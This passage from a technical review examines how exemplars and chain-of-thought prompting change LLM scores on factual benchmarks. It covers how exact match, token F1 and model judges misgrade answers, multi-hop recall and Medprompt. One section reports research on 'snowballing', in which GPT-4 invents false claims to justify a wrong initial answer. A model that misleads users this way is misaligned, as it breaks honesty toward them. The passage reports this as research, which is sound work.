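| Structural (evidence in tables or text) | 43.1 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | +1.7 |
| Multifaceted (several facts) | 53.2 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 53.6 | +0.4 |
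| Multilingual | 45.0 | 43.4 | 42.8 | 41.3 | −3.7 |
| Domain-specific (health and science) | 42.5 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 38.7 | −3.8 |
| Temporal (facts that change) | 43.4 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 37.4 | −6.0 |
| **All questions** | **46.9** | **46.8** | **47.2** | **47.1** | **+0.2** |

The overall score barely changes, but scores on individual question types change by up to 6 points. The two largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, because there were 1,736 adversarial and 3,296 temporal questions.

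On adversarial questions, exemplars alone lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and reasoning alone lowered it by 2.5, but together they raised it by 5.1. The exemplars with reasoning may have taught the model to check a claim piece by piece, a method that "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify. One exemplar asks whether there is a capital called Mogadishu, and its answer explains what Mogadishu is before checking whether it is a capital. Checking each part this way could expose an altered detail.

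The temporal loss also appears only when exemplars and reasoning are combined. Facts that changed after training don't seem to be the main difficulty, although reasoning can't supply them. *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the paper, reports that GPT-3.5 with few-shot CoT had nearly the same F1 on outdated facts (35.6) as on updated ones (33.9). A change in how readily the model answers "Yes" could matter more. "Yes" is the right answer to 57.6% of the temporal questions, so a model that always gave that answer would beat every GPT-3.5 score in that row.

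On domain-specific questions, accuracy fell by 3.8 points while macro-F1 rose from 35.6 to 40.3. Macro-F1 weights the three answers equally, so the model probably got better at the less common answers and worse at the most common one.

The two few-shot prompts use different example questions, and the plain few-shot prompt lacks the instruction to provide evidence, which the other three prompts include. These differences may explain part of the apparent effect of reasoning.

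The reasoning in the exemplars can also be too elaborate. When Hu and colleagues replaced their three exemplars with ones that had more complex reasoning, accuracy on a subset of 1,400 questions fell from 43.3% to 40.0%, and accuracy on adversarial questions fell from 49.0% to 37.5%. Llama 3 had similar trouble with the three-step exemplars in MHQA.

### IPBench: legal memory and calculation

*IPBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on intellectual property, including patents, trademarks and copyright. It has 10,374 items in English and Chinese across 20 tasks. Some tasks test memory of the law and others require applying it. The CoT prompt had no exemplars and only added "Let's think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt, so the comparison isolates that cue. But the zero-shot prompt already asked the model to answer "thoughtfully" and to give its answer at the end, so some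 models may have reasoned under both prompts.

CoT lowered the overall accuracy of all eight models tested with it. Wang and colleagues describe the drop as 0.4 to 0.6 points, but their results fit that range for only four models, including GPT-4o-mini, which fell from 72.6% to 72.0%. The other four lost 3.2 to 15.5 points, with the two largest losses in small models specialised in law. GPT-4o scored 75.3% zero-shot but has no CoT result.

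Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead a model to overthink questions that rely on memory. Results on two tasks support this. All eight models did worse with CoT at recalling legal clauses, but six of the eight did better at calculating compensation for an infringement, which takes arithmetic as well as law. GPT-4o-mini fell from 87.5% to 85.9% on recall and rose from 59.5% to 62.0% on compensation. Neither change is large, but the direction is fairly consistent across models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also beat the best non-reasoning model by 5.7 points on compensation, although it scored lower overall.

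Three exemplars without written reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about 1 point on the 16 multiple-choice tasks that Wang and colleagues ran under both prompts. Its scores stayed level or fell on the four tasks that test memory of legal concepts, clauses, legal changes and cases. The largest gain was 8.7 points, on finding a design that avoids infringing a patent.

### Which patterns recur

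The best-supported pattern is that written reasoning helps when a question involves calculation and does little or nothing for recall. Results on IPBench's compensation and clause tasks fit this pattern, as do GPT-4's results on the school and law exams. GPT-4o's losses on MHQA are consistent with it but can't confirm it, because the exemplars and the reasoning changed at the same time.

The evidence for the gain on adversarial questions and the loss on temporal ones comes only from Pinocchio, using one set of three exemplars. The evidence that GPT-3.5's results on factoid and diagnostic questions differ from those on prognostic and preventive questions comes only from MHQA. Llama 3.1 shows nearly the opposite pattern on MHQA, with its largest gains on prognostic and preventive questions, so the difference may reflect how a particular model responds to the prompt more than what the questions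 require.

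## Questions from web searches: why examples raise F1 more than correctness

To score a multiple-choice test, a program only has to find the letter the model chose. When a model answers in its own words, exemplars can change both how it phrases the answer and whether the answer is right, and both affect exact match and token F1. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* by having people check the answers.

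The test used 301 questions drawn at random from NQ-Open, a benchmark built from the Google queries in Natural Questions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from the generation before GPT-4, answered them closed-book, once zero-shot and once with 64 exemplars from the benchmark's training set. The exemplars were bare question-and-answer pairs, so the comparison measures the effect of exemplars without reasoning. GPT-4 was used only as a judge.

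Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it or whether it came from the reference list. They disagreed on 13.6% of the 1,490 distinct answers from the study's twelve systems, and a third person settled those cases.

| Scored by | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6 | 33.9 | +21.3 |
| Token F1 | 27.5 | 50.5 | +23.0 |
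| BEM (a small model trained to compare answers) | 63.5 | 59.5 | −4.0 |
| text-davinci-003 as judge | 77.1 | 67.8 | −9.3 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 68.8 | 68.8 | 0.0 |
| People | 71.4 | 75.8 | +4.4 |

Examples nearly tripled the exact-match score, but human judges marked only 4.4 percentage points more answers correct, or about 13 questions. The standard error of that difference would be about 3.6 points if the two scores were independent. On a second set, 444 questions from a 2002 question-answering competition, the human-judged gain was 1 point.

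The exact-match gain can be divided between correctness and form. Kamalloo and colleagues added every answer that people accepted to the reference list and then rescored, so exact match is the product of two shares:

$$\text{EM} = A \times m$$

where $A$ is the human-judged accuracy and $m$ is the share of right answers that matched one of the original references. Zero-shot, $m$ was only 17.6%. With exemplars it was 44.7%. If accuracy had risen and $m$ had stayed at 17.6%, exact match would have gone from 12.6% to 13.4%. Taking the two changes in the opposite order credits 2.0 points to accuracy. Either way, at least 19 of the 21.3 points came from right answers that now matched a reference.

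This also distorts comparisons between systems. The other ten systems in the study looked up Wikipedia passages, and all of them beat text-davinci-003 on exact match. But when people scored the answers, text-davinci-003 with exemplars came first.

### How a right answer scores 0.25

One mismatch that Kamalloo and colleagues list has the reference "1995" and the answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Normalisation removes "the", which leaves seven tokens, and one of them is in the reference. Precision is 1/7 and recall is 1:

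$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{7} \times 1}{\frac{1}{7} + 1} = 0.25$$

This correct answer scores half as much as the wrong answer "Marcel Proust" did against "Marcel Duchamp". In general, an answer of $n$ tokens that contains the whole $k$-token reference has an F1 of $2k/(n+k)$, so each extra token lowers the score.

Without exemplars, text-davinci-003 tended to write long statements with extra information. The 64 exemplars showed it what a short answer looks like. Kamalloo and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but shorter answers would explain why so many more of its correct answers matched a reference answer.

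Exact match also rejects correct answers for reasons other than length. Across all twelve systems, people accepted 493 answers that it had rejected. Half of these meant the same as a reference but used different words. Another 21% answered questions with several acceptable answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference ("1960" against "July 4, 1960"). Most of the remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. Exemplars can show a model how specific to be, but they can't fix errors or omissions in the references.

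### Written reasoning and answer extraction

A chain of thought left in the scored text lowers F1 for the same reason as a long sentence. Here is the Jordan question again, with an invented chain of thought in the third row:

| Text that the program scores | Tokens | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | 7 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Jordan first retired in 1993 and returned to the Chicago Bulls in March 1995. The answer is 1995. | 16 | 0 | 0.12 |
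| The same text, keeping only what follows "The answer is" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Extracting the answer before scoring removes the penalty for extra words, provided the program finds the answer. Few-shot examples can set the form of the last line, and Kojima and colleagues used a second call to the model to do the same in zero-shot CoT. A more recent method is to have the model put its answer between tags. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) does this on HotpotQA, whose questions each combine several facts. The program scores only the last tagged answer, by exact match. If there are no tags, it scores the last sentence instead, so "The answer is 1995" would count as wrong even if 1995 is correct.

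A faulty extractor can make exemplars look more useful than they are. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found this problem in common testing software for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The software took the last number in the output as the answer, but with zero-shot CoT the models often put the answer in a formatted box, which the software misread. After the team corrected the extraction, exemplars no longer helped most recent open models, though they still helped older ones such as Llama 2 7B. The team also tested exemplars whose questions and reasoning were replaced with "xxx", keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is". Even these raised scores with the uncorrected software. These tests covered mathematics and didn't measure fact recall, but the same scoring error could occur with any kind of question.

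The program also has to process the answers from both prompts in the same way. If it cuts a few-shot CoT answer down to "1995" but scores the zero-shot answer as a whole sentence, the few-shot CoT prompt gains 0.75 in F1 on the Jordan question, even though both answers contain the correct year.

### Model judges and false details

Model judges avoid most of these wording problems. Kamalloo and colleagues gave each judge the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. GPT-4 accepted 72% of the 493 right answers that exact match had rejected.

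But the judges also accepted long answers with false or unsupported details. People marked 86 of the zero-shot answers wrong, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers couldn't trace to a source. Text-davinci-003 accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. Such answers are hard to catch because the details can be convincing. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, the model named Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976, and added plenty of convincing detail.

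These errors are enough to explain why no judge ranked the few-shot prompt higher. Removing the wrongly accepted answers would lower the zero-shot score to 67.1% with text-davinci-003 as judge, 57.5% with BEM and 65.8% with GPT-4, all below the few-shot scores. This assumes that the judges made few such errors on the few-shot answers, because Kamalloo and colleagues didn't examine those answers in the same way.

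The text and table in the paper's appendix seem inconsistent about GPT-4's judgements. The text ranks the zero-shot prompt just ahead of the few-shot prompt, but the table gives both 68.8%, or 207 of 301 answers. Most likely, the text lists two tied results in the order of the table. The text also says GPT-4's judgements follow the same trends as those of text-davinci-003. That is roughly true of the twelve systems together but not of these two prompts, since the 9.3-point zero-shot lead disappears when GPT-4 judges the answers. The table is probably right, since its GPT-4 scores average 3.3 points below the human ones, as the text reports. On the 2002 competition questions, GPT-4 did score the zero-shot answers higher.

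GPT-4 made a different kind of mistake when it rejected two answers that were identical to a reference. One was "Jermaine Jackson", for a question about who sings with Michael Jackson on a song. Kamalloo and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence in what it remembered. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency directly in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing references with wrong answers and telling judges to grade by the reference provided. With plausible wrong answers on NQ-Open, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 96.9% to 83.9%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.5% to 98.3%.

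### How factual benchmarks are graded now

Most newer benchmarks of short factual answers use a model as the grader. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used one, SimpleQA. It contains 4,326 questions that are hard for GPT-4 models, each with a single short answer. A prompted ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

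SimpleQA's main score is also an F1, but it has nothing to do with shared words:

$$F = \frac{2CG}{C+G}$$

where $C$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $G$ is the share answered correctly among those the model attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and scored 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 28.9% right but scored 35.0, because it declined to answer 35% of the questions. A prompt can therefore change this score by making a model more or less willing to guess.

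Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. In a separate check, the grader marked 56 of 1,000 human answers incorrect, and 15 of those marks were mistakes. Those mistakes affected only 1.5% of the answers but accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent failures.

For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) graded each response ten times with the original grading prompt and read the ones whose grades varied most. Extra information, approximate numbers and hedged answers caused much of the inconsistency. Their revised prompt, which they ran on GPT-4.1, sets an acceptable range for numbers and tells the grader to judge only the direct answer, ignoring anything else in the response that doesn't contradict the reference.

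Under that rule, a long answer with the right name and a false detail about something else can pass. But under the SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), an answer that "adds a false claim" is incorrect. Long zero-shot answers have more room for false claims, so the choice of rule could change how much exemplars seem to help.

Recent checks of graders look good at first sight:

| Source | Grader | Compared with | Result |
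|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two people, 400 short answers | Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 0.97; 0.95 between the two people |
| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A GPT-5 grader, 4,160 answers | 98.2% agreement |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three people, answers from four models | 90 to 93% agreement |

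In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the grader ranked the four models in the same order as people did but scored each one 0.9 to 2.0 points too high. If its error varied that much between two prompts, grader error alone could produce a 1-point gain.

Grading is much easier with a reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that recent models comparing an answer with a reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Without a reference, even strong models accepted too many wrong answers. The team tested only questions with a single correct answer, and didn't test whether the grader would wrongly accept vague answers or several guesses at once.

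Comparing answers with references can misjudge whether they are right. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people checked answers from five systems, including GPT-4, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA by looking up the facts instead of relying on the references. A yes-or-no model judge given only the references accepted about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected about 20% of the right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. When the judge was also given retrieved facts and a fixed form to fill in, it rejected about 8% of the right answers but accepted about 7% of the wrong ones.

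## Questions that combine several facts

One fact is enough to answer most of the web-search questions above. "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" requires two facts, that his father was Louis XIII and that Louis XIII was born on 27 September 1601. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

Writing down the intermediate answer can help because a language model produces one token at a time, with a fixed number of processing layers for each. To answer directly, the model has to identify Louis XIII partway through those layers and find his birth date in the remaining ones, before it writes the first token of the date. If it writes "Louis XIII" first, the name becomes part of the text it reads, and it can use every layer to find the date. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies of models'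 internals, which found that a model often identifies the intermediate name correctly but doesn't use it in later layers.

### MoreHopQA: two facts and a further step

*MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) takes two-hop questions from three existing datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) and adds a further step to each. The Louis XIV question, for example, now asks for the date three weeks after his father's birth, which is 18 October 1601. Other questions ask for the number of letters in a name or for its last letter. The added step prevents the model from simply copying the answer from a source.

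To save money, the team ran GPT-4 Turbo on only 150 of the 1,118 questions. Every prompt included the two Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the facts, so the questions test whether the model can combine facts rather than recall them. The six prompts used zero, two or three exemplars, each with and without CoT. The ± figures in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Prompt | Two-hop, EM | Two-hop, token F1 | With added step, EM | With added step, token F1 |
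|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 87.3 ± 6.0 | 91.3 ± 4.2 | 51.3 ± 8.7 | 53.1 ± 8.3 |
| Two exemplars | 88.0 ± 6.0 | 90.9 ± 4.9 | 72.0 ± 7.3 | 73.4 ± 7.0 |
| Three exemplars | 88.7 ± 5.3 | 91.1 ± 4.5 | 68.7 ± 7.3 | 70.1 ± 7.4 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 88.0 ± 5.3 | 91.7 ± 4.3 | 72.7 ± 7.3 | 72.7 ± 7.3 |
| Two exemplars with CoT | 88.7 ± 5.3 | 92.3 ± 3.9 | 73.3 ± 7.3 | 74.4 ± 7.1 |
| Three exemplars with CoT | 90.7 ± 5.3 | 93.5 ± 4.2 | 72.0 ± 7.3 | 73.1 ± 6.9 |

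On the plain two-hop questions, the choice of prompt made almost no difference. GPT-4 Turbo could connect the two facts it was given without writing out any steps. Small models can't always do this. In a test with invented birth years, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters scored at most about 50% on a two-hop question with all the facts in the prompt, where guessing would score 33.3%.

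The choice of prompt mattered much more with the added step. Few-shot CoT with two exemplars beat zero-shot prompting by 22.0 points, far more than chance would explain. (The paper's text gives GPT-4's gain as 23.0 points, but its results show that gain for Llama 3 70B.) The other five prompts are too close together to rank, with a difference of 4.7 points, or seven questions, between the best and worst.

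Reasoning doesn't account for all of the 22-point gain. Two exemplars without CoT gained 20.7 points, and CoT without exemplars gained 21.3. If they fixed different problems, using both should have gained about 42 points, so they probably fixed much the same one. The exemplars may have helped partly by showing GPT-4 the right form for an answer. But when the team asked the added step by itself, with the date already filled in, two exemplars gained only 6.7 points, though the answers took the same form. The exemplars may also have led GPT-4 to work through the problem without being told to. It could do this before giving its answer, because the program scored only the text between two answer tags.

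For Llama 3 70B, by contrast, which was tested on all 1,118 questions, nearly all of the gain in exact match came from reasoning. Two exemplars without CoT raised its score only from 36.2% to 38.1%, and adding reasoning raised it to 59.2%.

### Right answers with wrong sub-answers

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without working through both hops. If the question asks for a date and the paragraphs mention only one, the model can guess that date without identifying the person the question is about. To look for such shortcuts, Schnitzler and colleagues asked five related questions for each item: the original two-hop question, each hop separately, the added step alone, and the added step joined to the second hop.

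With two chain-of-thought examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got all six questions right for 38.7% of the items. For another 28.7%, it answered the two-hop question correctly but got at least one of the separate hops wrong, which the team classed as shortcut reasoning.

These figures probably understate GPT-4's performance, because the team counted only exact matches as correct, and a single mismatch in six ruled an item out. On the question about the first hop ("Who is the father of Louis XIV?"), GPT-4's exact match was 72.7% but its token F1 was 84.0%. A gap that wide suggests that some of the apparent shortcuts were cases where GPT-4 gave the correct name in a slightly different form.

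### The compositionality gap

A closed-book question adds another way to fail, because the model may not know one of the facts. To separate that problem from trouble combining facts, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the compositionality gap. It counts only the questions for which the model gets both facts right when asked for them separately:

$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{\text{both facts right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both facts right}}$$

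Suppose a model gives both facts correctly for 80 of 100 two-hop questions and answers 50 of those 80 correctly. It gets the other 30 wrong, so its gap is 30/80, or 37.5%. The calculation excludes the 20 questions for which it didn't give both facts correctly.

Models can be much better at recalling single facts than at combining them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models trained on facts about 100,000 invented people. Some models correctly answered up to 97% of single-fact questions about people who were left out of the training on two-hop questions, which combine two facts. But they usually failed when asked for the birthday of such a person's friend, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday separately.

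Press and colleagues also proposed self-ask, a form of few-shot CoT with a fixed layout. Its exemplars show the model how to write a follow-up question, answer it, and continue until it can answer the original question. For the Louis XIV question, the first follow-up question would be who his father was.

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested a related approach on nine models and 1,433 closed-book questions from six datasets. They gave the model a correct list of sub-questions instead of asking it to find them. One method put the whole list in one prompt with a few exemplars. Another used a separate call for each sub-question and inserted the earlier answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models on Bamboogle, a set of questions by Press and colleagues.

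| Model | Original question only | Sub-questions in one prompt | One call per sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 | 72.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 87.0 |

Splitting the question raised the two open models' scores by 23 to 29 points. Because the sub-questions don't contain the missing facts, these models must have stored many facts that they failed to use when given the whole question. The stronger models gained little or got worse. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the six datasets, asking each sub-question in a separate call lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 53.9% to 46.1%. Each call left out the original question, so the model had less context, and a mistake in one answer carried over into the next question.

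Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to work through the steps internally. But GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning set to medium, so even its 84.6% without sub-questions is closer to a zero-shot CoT score than to a direct one. The result shows that GPT-5.1 doesn't need a person to split the question for it, not that it can do without the steps. (Results on MuSiQue and StrategyQA across 14 models appear in "A survey of 110 papers and 14 models: where step-by-step answers help".)

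### Comparing two birth dates

Comparing two people's ages also takes two facts, although neither lookup depends on the other. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on this in mid-2023. They chose 4,779 people from Wikipedia whose birth dates GPT-3.5 could give correctly, and GPT-4 gave 99% of them correctly. They then drew 1,000 random pairs from each of several periods and asked GPT-4 whether one person was born before the other. They told it to answer yes or no concisely so that it wouldn't write the dates first.

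| Both people born in | GPT-4, accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 71.1 | 51.0 |
| 1900–1910 | 52.3 | 54.5 |

GPT-4 did no better than guessing for people born in the same decade, even though it could have given almost every date if asked. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the difference between the rows may reflect how many relevant examples were in the training data. The size of the age gap could matter too, since a vague sense of when two people lived is often enough if their births are decades apart, but not if they are a year or two apart.

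When GPT-4 wrote the dates before comparing them, it got the examples in the paper right. Allen-Zhu and Li don't give an accuracy for this condition, so the size of the benefit for GPT-4 is unknown. They did measure it in small models that they trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. These models could state nearly everyone's birth date and college major. The researchers then trained them further on questions about 25,000 of the people and tested them on others, with these results:

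| Question | Guessing | Answered directly | Fact stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 86.4 | 98.6 |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2 | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| Does this person's major rank above that one's? | 50.5 | 52.2 | 96.4 |
| How many places apart are the two majors? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 89.1 |

The models learned an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors from the questions, but they could use it only after writing down the relevant majors. When they answered without naming the majors first, they barely beat guessing. Adding training examples that stated the facts didn't fix this. Models trained that way still scored 53.7% on the ranking question when they had to answer directly.

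The comparison itself isn't the obstacle. GPT-4 can tell whether the sum of two small numbers is even without writing out the sum, as long as the numbers are in the prompt. It has more trouble when it must first recall the things it is comparing. This differs from the arithmetic problems that made CoT famous, where the written steps mostly contain calculations. Here, a useful chain of thought may just be two dates. ("Recalling a single fact: what reasoning adds" covers questions with nothing to combine.)

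Writing out steps can also help a model recall a fact that it can't recall directly. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. Bible verses are numbered, unlike the novel's sentences, so GPT-4 could often find the previous verse by identifying the number of the verse it was given, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number.

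### Defending a wrong first answer

An explanation that follows the answer can add errors. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set, the only one that tests remembered facts, asked whether any US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The other two asked whether a number was prime and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

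GPT-4 started its response with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time. When that answer was wrong, it went on to justify it. For example, when asked whether any US senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it said yes and named John P. Hale. In a new conversation, it correctly said that Hale went to Bowdoin College.

Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The model makes a false claim to support an earlier mistake, though it can recognise the claim as false when asked about it separately. GPT-4 rejected the false claim in 323 of its 435 wrong senator answers. In the other 112, it may have had the fact wrong.

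The team then added "Let's think step by step" to the same questions. The table shows how many of the 500 answers in each set were wrong.

| Questions | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot CoT | ChatGPT, zero-shot | ChatGPT, zero-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 435 | 0 | 153 | 0 |
| Prime numbers | 374 | 37 | 339 | 2 |
| Flights | 442 | 21 | 410 | 139 |
| **All 1,500** | **1,251** | **58** | **902** | **141** |

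GPT-4 has a higher error rate than ChatGPT with zero-shot prompting (83% against 60%) but a lower one with CoT (4% against 9%). A comparison that used only one of these prompts could therefore favor either model.

The perfect score on the senator questions may not reflect better reasoning, because the right answer was always "No". Zhang and colleagues removed every pair for which such a senator existed. Reasoning may have helped GPT-4 check each senator's education, but it would also have got a perfect score if the new prompt had simply led it to answer "No" every time. Adding some questions with the answer "Yes" would distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4 also improved on the prime-number questions, where the right answer was always "Yes", so a general shift towards "No" can't explain both improvements, though the two kinds of question are very different.

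When a model writes out its reasoning, it can also make a false claim and then build on it. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained a false claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked about it separately. In one answer about flights, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then used the one that didn't exist.

### Newer models without written steps

A test of whether newer models still need written steps has to keep them from writing any and also rule out shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because her name and that country often appear together. The team therefore excluded questions where the person and the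 answer might have appeared together in the training data.

Invented facts avoid the problem, but they may be harder to combine than ordinary ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts and tested them without written reasoning. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned before fine-tuning.

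In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions from real facts that seldom appear together. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). The model had to answer immediately. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

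| Model | Two-hop questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 |

The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information but gives the model more tokens to compute over. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but still put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the score at slightly under 10%.

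These models still depended heavily on written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly and, with reasoning, 96.8% of the full set of two-, three- and four-hop questions. Without reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, so it got fewer than a third of the two-hop questions right. That implies a compositionality gap of roughly 70% or more, which almost disappeared when the model could write out its steps.

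OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since narrowed the difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher performance without written reasoning on tasks that need several sequential steps, including multi-hop lookups. The model scored near the maximum on the test suite as a whole, so the suite can't measure its limits precisely. For GPT-4 and most of its successors, though, a low score on two-hop questions under direct answering is weak evidence of whether the model knows the two facts.

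## Medical licensing questions: an engineered prompt for GPT-4

Medical licensing exams often put a two-hop question inside a patient's story. In one example, a 57-year-old man has a wasted forearm, a stiff leg and abnormal reflexes, and the candidate has to choose what is most likely associated with the cause. The answer is a mutation in the gene SOD1. The candidate has to recognise that the man has ALS, a motor neuron disease the question doesn't name, and then recall a gene linked to it.

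The question comes from MedQA, a benchmark of exam questions that Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). Its US part has 10,178 questions for training and 1,273 for testing, each with four options. Of 100 questions that Jin and colleagues sampled, 98 described a patient and 2 asked for a single fact.

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on medical licensing test questions with five ordinary exemplars. In November, a Microsoft team reported 90.2% without fine-tuning, using a much more elaborate prompting method they named Medprompt (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). Medprompt extends few-shot CoT by using different exemplars for each question and choosing the final answer by majority vote over several runs.

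### How Medprompt works

The preparation happens once, using the training questions:

1. GPT-4 reads a training question and its options, writes out its reasoning and picks an answer.
2. If the answer is right, the program stores the question, the reasoning and the answer. If it is wrong, the program discards all three.
3. An embedding model turns each stored question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

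The program then does the following for each test question:

4. It turns the test question into a vector too, and finds the five stored questions with the most similar vectors.
5. It puts those five before the test question as exemplars, each with the reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for it.
6. It shuffles the answer options, and GPT-4 reasons and picks one. This happens five times, with a new shuffle each time.
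7. The option that GPT-4 picked most often is the final answer.

The measure of similarity in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Step 2 is what lets the method do without human experts. It catches reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but not bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. It also removes the questions that GPT-4 finds hardest, so the exemplars come from those it can already answer. (Parts of the paper describe GPT-4 as explaining an answer it was given, but the prompt template and the algorithm leave the answer out. If GPT-4 had seen it, the check would catch very little.)

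The vote in step 7 helps when the model wavers but leans the right way. Suppose each run gets a question right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the wrong runs all pick the same wrong option. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is then

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

This is 0.84 when $p = 0.7$, so voting helps, but only 0.32 when $p = 0.4$, so voting hurts. Real runs share a model and a set of exemplars, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and voting has a smaller effect.

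Shuffling the answer options makes the five runs less likely to repeat an error caused by option order. If GPT-4 tends to pick option A when it is unsure, it could pick the same wrong answer in all five runs, and that answer would win the vote. Shuffling spreads these errors across different answers, which makes them easier to outvote.

### Where the points came from

Nori, King and colleagues (2023) reported the 81.4% in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. They deliberately kept the prompt simple. GPT-4 scored 78.9% zero-shot. It answered with a single letter, and a setting in OpenAI's API steered it towards valid letters, so little of the gain from exemplars can come from answers being easier to read. The study drew a new random set of five exemplars for each question, although the Medprompt paper describes them as fixed. With exemplars chosen by clinicians, GPT-4 did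 about as well, scoring 82.3%.

The increase from 81.4% to 90.2% represents about 112 more correct answers and cuts the errors nearly in half. But the model may have changed as well as the prompt. The follow-up paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), attributes the 81.4% to GPT-4 as first released and the Medprompt score to GPT-4 Turbo.

The ablation adds the parts of Medprompt one at a time, so it is a better guide to the prompt's effect. The scores below come from Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*.

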